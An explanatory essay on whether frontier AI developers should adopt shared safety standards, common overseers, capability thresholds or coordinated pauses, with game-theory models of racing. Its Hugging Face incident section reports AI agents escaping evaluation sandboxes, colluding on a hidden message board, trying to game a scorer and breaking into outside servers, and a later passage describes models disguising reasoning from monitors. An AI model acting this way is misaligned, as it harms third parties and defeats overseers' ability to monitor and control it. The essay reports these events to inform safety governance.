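# Whether AI developers should share safety standards and oversight bodies before scaling further

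## What developers could share, and why the question became urgent in 2026

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. As of December 2026, each writes its own safety rules and mostly judges for itself whether it has followed them. In the second half of 2026, executives, employees and governments proposed ways to change that. Some wanted common standards, some a common overseer, and some conditions that every developer would have to meet before building a more capable system. The dispute is over which proposals developers should accept, if any, and whether they should do so before or after the next large increase in capability.

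The group of developers is small but loosely defined. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked Congress for rules aimed at "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". The same month, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, called on developers to test one another's models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". An agreement would need to define which developers it covers more precisely than either OpenAI or Musk did.

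Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data or training. A model first learns by predicting large amounts of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for succeeding. Developers scale both stages. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", the measures it listed included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models.

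AI systems now help develop AI. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that, by its own figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. When AI systems build more capable successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, no humans are involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that capability was growing too fast for safety work. He proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

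At present, an AI company sets its own terms for scaling in a document called a safety framework. The company identifies the dangers it considers most serious, such as help with cyberattacks, and defines a capability threshold for each, which is a measured level of ability that a model may pass only if the safeguards the company has specified are in place. For cyberattacks, the company would test how well the model breaks into software and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the company might have to tighten security around the model or restrict who can use it. The company's own staff then decide whether these measures are sufficient.

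OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how much of this process happens inside a single company. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" threshold. Later that month it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Companies should revise outdated rules, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged the model against it and could change it while a model was close to reaching it, and no other developer had a say in any of these steps.

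Existing laws already address part of this. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In it, OpenAI also credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with the idea of "responsible scaling policies". The framework therefore has outside sources, but OpenAI still makes the judgement about any particular model.

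### Five forms of sharing

The arrangements below for sharing standards and oversight are ordered from weakest to strongest, by how much control a company gives up over the decision to build a model.

1. *Exchanging information on hazards and incidents.* Developers tell one another, and perhaps governments, what went wrong and what they found in testing. On 21 September 2026 OpenAI proposed common measurements and incident reporting protocols, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. A company that receives such a report stays free to do nothing about it.

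2. *Common written standards.* Several developers accept the same safety requirements in the same form, and each still judges its own compliance. In November 2026 ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The signatories undertook to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

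3. *A common overseer.* One outside body checks all the participating developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, with most of the money coming from industry. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation: an industry runs or funds such a body, which writes rules for its members and enforces them, sometimes under a government agency.

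4. *Common capability thresholds with conditions for passing them.* Developers agree on a measured level of ability and stay below it until they have met stated safety requirements. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits of this kind. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and developers would hold to them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not say where the first limit should lie, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

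5. *An agreed pause.* Several developers stop defined work under the same conditions. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The ranking is rough, because real proposals mix these arrangements. A common threshold needs a written standard to define it, and probably an overseer to decide when a developer has met the conditions. Developers could pace scaling through thresholds or by limiting its ingredients directly. The law firm Holland & Knight lists three ingredients that Amodei suggested: the computing power used for training, the nature of the training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

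Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. A company can admit them without consulting its competitors, and Anthropic committed to doing so in September 2026. They become a form of shared oversight only when several developers accept the same evaluators or the same terms for them.

Support for one arrangement also does not reliably predict support for another. Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked in June for a way to coordinate a pause, yet in November he still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants developers to be able to coordinate a pause but hopes they will never need to. They would lead to quite different agreements if other developers treated them as starting points for negotiation.

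### The Hugging Face incident

Several of the later proposals refer to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a model that takes actions on computers as well as producing text. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models behind the attack were its own, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

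Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept the agents off the public internet, and switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The research model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release, drove most of the activity.

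OpenAI wrote in its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others, and this grew into an unsanctioned message board. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They assigned one another work and looked for general ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway, while others declined to take part.

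OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI's summary lists attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a main motive. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI had built no such check into its version, so the attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's summary also covers this mistaken belief, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis. In both accounts, no person told the agents to attack anyone.

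OpenAI found out late. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. There had been earlier chances:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
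- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response in its technical report, but "should have" in the summary. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

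Nearly all of this relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read about 1,300 transcripts of what the models did and wrote, largely with the help of AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. But OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, which excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR's account is therefore good evidence of how the models behaved, but it establishes very little about how well OpenAI responded.

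Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during evaluations, and Meta made a similar disclosure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

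An OpenAI agent got into a government health website in Australia. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to the law firm Piper Alderman in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

### Why the incident raised the question of common rules

The simplest reason why one company's safety framework came to look like a concern for outsiders is that Hugging Face had no part in the decisions that exposed it to OpenAI's agents. Timing also mattered, because the damage happened during testing, with a model that was not for sale. A shared rule that took effect at release would have come too late to help. The risk processes in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

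In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said in November that the company was making serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and had paused some work to its own detriment. Having just had an accident, OpenAI has some interest in describing the problem as industry-wide, so the disclosures about Anthropic's and Meta's models are better evidence that it is.

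It is less clear which of the five arrangements would have helped. By OpenAI's account, many of the failures were ordinary. The company had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it was running by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but by then the company had the incident to learn from. One team had seen the message board, but the responsible leaders had not heard about it. A company can fix such failures without anyone else's agreement.

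The incident most directly supports sharing information, because several developers were running similar risky tests and could have learned from one another's near misses. If a shared overseer had been present and had the power to intervene, it might have questioned the decision in June to let the test continue. The incident is weaker evidence for common thresholds or a pause, because it shows that controls failed to keep up with models at one company, which is not enough to justify binding every company to the same limit.

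### Proposals from June to December 2026

- 4 June: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
- July: Hassabis proposes an American body to test models before release.
- After 21 July: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies back "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework able to slow AI development, according to Axios.
- September: OpenAI asks Congress for national rules limited to the frontier developers.
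- 12 September: Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, then global coordination.
- 15 September: OpenAI confirms that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google.
- 15 September: news breaks that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require embedded evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht.
- 21 September: OpenAI proposes common measurements and incident reporting protocols.
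- 22 September: 21 countries and the EU call for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
- 24 September: unnamed sources describe a plan by the three companies to launch their standards body without government oversight, in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
- 29 September: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, in Amodei's description.
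- 10 November: Australia announces plans for binding rules and a regulator for frontier AI, according to Piper Alderman.
- November: ten companies and six governments sign the Paris call.
- 22 November: Pachocki proposes common limits on capability.
- 30 November: OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards as the condition for passing each threshold.
- 30 November: Amodei sets out five principles for legislation, in an essay that also reveals a training delay at Anthropic, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
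- By 4 December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft sign the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

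## The case for agreeing common standards before the next increase in capability

A developer that slows down for safety work is the only one set back by the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its rivals. If every developer slowed down on the same terms, none would fall behind by being careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a thousand AI industry employees made similar arguments in 2026. They also thought time was short, because AI systems were starting to do the research that makes the next systems more capable.

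### What developers and their employees asked for

In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that shared standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". In the same statement, it complained about not knowing its rivals' standards.

It proposed two principles. The first is that developers should limit how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, raising the limit as safety techniques improve and people themselves become more capable. The second is that a developer must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

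The second principle alone would let a developer increase capability as far as its safeguards allowed. The first limits how capable even a perfectly aligned system can be, meaning one that reliably tries to do what people want, because OpenAI thinks people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI wrote that society must decide where to set this limit, but did not describe how.

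For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the conditions to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably people can tell what a model is doing from its outputs and written reasoning. Pachocki (2026) had explained in September, in *An Alien Mind*, why this worries the company. OpenAI tries to train its models on their results without rewarding or punishing the written reasoning, or chain of thought, behind them. Training then gives a model no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, and people can read it for signs of trouble.

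Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He concluded that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety requirements.

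According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that conclusion "reads oddly" from the man who runs research at the company shipping fastest. OpenAI had just announced that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Pachocki's explanation, in his essay, is that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that this did not mean he thought greatly accelerating such research was the right thing for the field to do collectively.

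On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed common limits for developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that one milestone that could allow developers to pass a limit would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He also warned that a run of AI-discovered advances in training methods could arrive as soon as 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

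In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful agents could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

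His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing access. They check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents and help assess alignment, including during training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
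3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which he expected to be considerably harder.

Amodei argued that companies would find it easier to set standards together once permanent evaluators could verify what each was doing. He wanted the companies to start while legislators were still at work, because laws take time and AI was moving quickly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the first step. Musk endorsed the call for pacing but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

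The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, including Pachocki, asked for less. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

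Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune that such agreement among the staff of bitter rivals was striking. Their agreement is better evidence of the problem than an executive's essay, because the signatories were not negotiating for their employers. But they agreed only that the world should be able to slow down, not on when it should do so or on what terms.

Anthropic had taken a similar position in June in *When AI builds itself*, which made its offer to slow down conditional on what other developers did.

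Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would help the leader stay ahead.

How much this matters depends on the kind of limit. A cap on the rate of progress roughly preserves the developers' current ranking. A common capability threshold stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so the leader gives up more by supporting it. Pachocki proposes a threshold. Amodei's second step could include both kinds of limit, and he had not said enough in September to show which Anthropic would prefer.

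### Safety as a collective action problem

Anthropic distinguishes between what it wants the whole industry to do and what it will do alone. In the registration document for its share offering, it stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, so this position is not necessarily hypocritical.

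In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which each company gains by underinvesting but all of them are worse off when they all do it.

An example with two developers, A and B, shows the mechanism. Each chooses to be cautious or to go fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for that developer.

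| | B is cautious | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A expects B to be cautious, it gets 3 by being cautious too and 4 by going fast, so it goes fast. If A expects B to go fast, it gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by going fast, so it goes fast again. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious.

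Trust does not solve this problem, because a developer would do better by going fast even if it were certain that its rival would keep a promise to be cautious. A written standard would not help either if each developer judged its own compliance and faced no consequences for breaking it.

The result changes if a developer that goes fast alone also suffers some of the harm it causes. Suppose this harm lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A developer now does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious, since it gets 3 rather than 2.5, but it still does better by going fast if its rival goes fast.

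A's choice now depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B being cautious. Caution gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Going fast gives it 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + 0.5*p*. Caution is better when *p* is greater than 2/3.

In this second game, two developers that both prefer caution can still end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will be cautious. Evaluators embedded at both companies could solve this problem without any punishment by convincing each developer that the other was probably being cautious. Each would then have its own reasons to be cautious too. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards makes most sense in a game like this one.

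Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five factors that make cooperation likelier. One is trust, which is the probability *p*. The other four affect the payoffs, and in the second game an improvement of half a point in any one of them lowers the trust that caution requires from 2/3 to 1/2:

- *Shared upside:* caution by both is worth more, 3.5 instead of 3. Developers might achieve this by pooling their safety research.
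- *Low exposure:* being the only cautious developer costs less, so that it gets 1.5 instead of 1. Customers who prefer a developer that meets the standard would have this effect.
- *Low advantage:* going fast alone is worth less, 2 instead of 2.5. Liability for accidents could bring this about.
- *Shared downside:* a race is worse for both, at 1.5 instead of 2. Developers might come to see it this way after an accident that made the public distrust all of them.

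The last factor can apply when developers recognise a danger they had underestimated, without anyone making a race more dangerous. The Hugging Face incident may have led them to do so.

In the first game, where even a trusted rival goes fast, the remedy is a penalty for going fast. A penalty greater than 1 reduces the payoff from going fast to below the payoff from caution, which is 3 when the rival is cautious and 1 when the rival goes fast. Caution is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so the developers need to trust whoever imposes the penalty but not each other.

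They also need an overseer that can detect violations. If it catches only half of them, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same average effect as it would if every violation were caught. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large, which might be more than any voluntary body could collect.

Repeated play can sometimes make an overseer unnecessary. Suppose the developers play the first game repeatedly, and each stays cautious until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Caution is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one half. This works only if each developer can see what the other did and expects the race to continue.

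One of the better arguments for agreeing before the next increase in capability is that developers may soon have less reason to cooperate. A developer that expects many more rounds with its rivals has a reason to protect its reputation. If it comes to believe that the next model could improve itself and leave everyone else behind, later rounds and the threat of retaliation stop mattering to it. Pachocki's forecast for 2027 implies that this belief could spread soon.

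It is hard to tell which game frontier developers are playing, and they may not all be playing the same one. A company that expects a serious accident to harm everyone, itself included, is closer to the second game. A company that considers the risk remote, or expects the harm to fall on others, is in the first. Evaluators who reassure companies in the second game would give those in the first no reason to slow down, so an agreement that included both would need penalties.

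### Whether knowing more about rivals makes a race safer

In the second game, information about a rival can make caution possible. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a less comforting result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of safety, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. The teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind a rival winning. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

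Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

Knowing the gap between them can lead teams to cut safety, most clearly when there are two teams at maximum enmity. Suppose both know that one leads by 0.2 in capability. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the follower could win by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore limits its safety level to 0.2, and would set it lower if its lead were narrower. When neither team knows the gap, neither can adjust its precautions to it, and cutting safety makes any success more dangerous but only somewhat more likely.

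Solving the model for these two teams gives the following chances of disaster. Capability ranges from 0 to 1 in the first column and from 0 to 2 in the second, so skill matters more relative to cutting corners in the second.

| What the teams know | Capability from 0 to 1 | Capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

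Much of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability, which real developers measure constantly. Also learning the rival's capability adds no danger in the first column and about eight percentage points in the second.

OpenAI took roughly that last step in November, when Pachocki published its internal perplexity scores. He admitted that the scores showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

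Microsoft soon followed when Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, in "the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would do the same. Anthropic had not, and thezvi suggested this was because it had just gone public and was in a legally restricted quiet period until 14 December.

The 2013 model gives some reason for concern about this exchange. In that model, a small gap between teams leads them to cut safety, and Microsoft and OpenAI now know how close two of their models are. Pachocki also told every competitor that OpenAI's models began producing "groundbreaking results" in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (lower is better), which a rival could treat as either a warning or a target.

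But the model does not account for why OpenAI published its figures. The model's teams choose their safety levels once, cannot make agreements and compete for a single prize. OpenAI published the figures to help developers agree on a limit, and wrote in its 30 November statement that it did not want a race with one winner. The figures could help show whether developers are keeping to an agreement, if one follows. Without an agreement, competitors will only have learned how they compare with each other, which is the situation Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned about.

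Neither outcome was visible by early December. Microsoft's reply suggests that disclosure can spread, but Microsoft published a score, which is much easier than accepting a limit. It would be safer for developers to report their figures in confidence to a common overseer, which would announce only whether anyone had reached the agreed limit. Developers could then check compliance without learning how close the race was.

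### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Developers who agreed on a limit would still have to work out what happens when one of them finds something dangerous. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a five-step procedure for this in *Coordinated pausing*.

1. *Evaluation.* Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test of this kind, so developers would need to agree on how to contain their tests as well as how to respond to the results.

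2. *The first pause.* Each time a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development. The agreement would have to define failure in advance. Otherwise a developer that wanted to continue could decide that its model had passed.

3. *Notification.* The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work. This is where the scheme goes beyond one company's safety framework, because rivals can no longer take full advantage of the first developer's pause. Notification has a drawback too: it tells them that the capability is within reach.

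4. *Analysis.* Researchers study the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place. They have good reason to share this work, since all of them are waiting for the result.

5. *Resumption.* Developers resume the paused work only when they have met certain safety thresholds. Pachocki's milestone for monitoring could serve as one.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what leads developers to pause. In the first, developers pause voluntarily and face public pressure if they do not. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. In the third, one auditor evaluates the models of all the participating developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause.

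The two-developer games suggest when each version would work. In the second game, voluntary pausing could be enough if the developers already trust one another, and a shared auditor could supply that trust if they don't. In the first game, the developers need either a signed agreement with penalties for breaking it or a legal requirement to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but recognised that competition law could seriously obstruct an agreement among rivals.

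A developer also has a motive to test less thoroughly if a failed evaluation would stop its work. The third step weakens this motive, because rivals have to stop too, but the pause affects developers unequally. A developer with a weaker model may have no related work to pause and could spend the time catching up. A shared auditor that chose the tests would make it harder to test less thoroughly. The unequal effect is harder to avoid, and a leading developer would have to accept it as part of the agreement.

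Coordinated pausing also acts later than the limit on general capability that OpenAI favours. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observed. Pausing begins once a dangerous capability exists, while a general limit is meant to stop developers before that point. However, a general limit may also hold back models that would have turned out to be harmless. Developers could combine the two by setting a general limit and agreeing on a procedure for dangerous capabilities that appear unexpectedly below it.

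### A number, an enforcer and a timetable

The five-step scheme makes it easier to see what is missing from OpenAI's statement of 30 November. OpenAI named a family of measurements and a subject for the first safety test, but it did not give a number for the first threshold or say how monitorable a model would have to be before a developer could go further.

Pachocki's essay a week earlier also did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters findings cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

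OpenAI may have had good reason to leave out the number, since rivals could have suspected it of picking a limit that suited its own models if it had chosen one by itself. Its figures still give negotiators a starting point. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, so a limit meant to take effect before they appear would have to be above 0.70. How much room that leaves depends on how close the best unreleased models already are to that range, and most developers have not published their results.

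The lack of an enforcer is a more serious problem. In September Pachocki wrote of "widely mandated safety bars" and listed auditors, government agencies and international bodies that could enforce them. OpenAI's November statement mentions none of these. It acknowledges that interpreting the standards would require "some degree of judgment" but does not specify whose. If each company used its own judgment, the companies would share only the wording of the standards, and a developer in the first game would still do best by going fast.

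OpenAI also set no date for agreeing the first threshold and did not commit to stop scaling in the meantime. This is awkward for an argument that depends on acting soon, because a developer could sincerely support common standards and keep building more capable models while the talks lasted. Companies could slow down voluntarily, as Pachocki hopes, but each would then be doing so without the assurance that the standards were supposed to provide.

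To set a timetable, developers would have to address what Pachocki himself called the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects people to need capable, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to protect against dangerous agents that others build. Agreeing on a limit too early might hold back those defences. He wrote that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness", but neither he nor OpenAI has said how developers under an agreement would distinguish a model that defenders need from one that only a competitor needs.

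## The case for a standards body run by the industry

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November left open who would enforce a common standard. The body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July could enforce it, with a majority of independent experts on its board and oversight by the US government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked on a similar plan, reportedly without the government. That is a large omission because FINRA, the brokers' regulator they are copying, gets most of its power from federal law.

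### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argued that commercial and geopolitical competition was pushing AI forward faster than people could understand it. His standards body would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes its parameters. All other models are exempt.
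2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
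5. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities.

At first, the body would consult developers when designing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis expected it to update the tests about every quarter. He also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough.

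Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers had a new reason to want predictable rules after the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June with an export-control order. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released, with no established procedure to follow.

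Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed regulating technology, saw merit in it. Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, but Altman and Amodei were promoting different models at the time. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

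Kahn says the review would begin at least 30 days before release. Hassabis's essay sets 30 days as the maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model a few days before launch. Any rule tied to release, including this one, would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

Hassabis gave no date for making the tests compulsory and did not say who would decide whether they were reliable enough. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who directs the safety organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

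### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. Almost all the more specific details come from unnamed sources. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were holding talks before Amodei published his essay on 12 September.

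On 24 September, The Information described a more detailed plan for a body the companies tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan passed on the report without verifying it. The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

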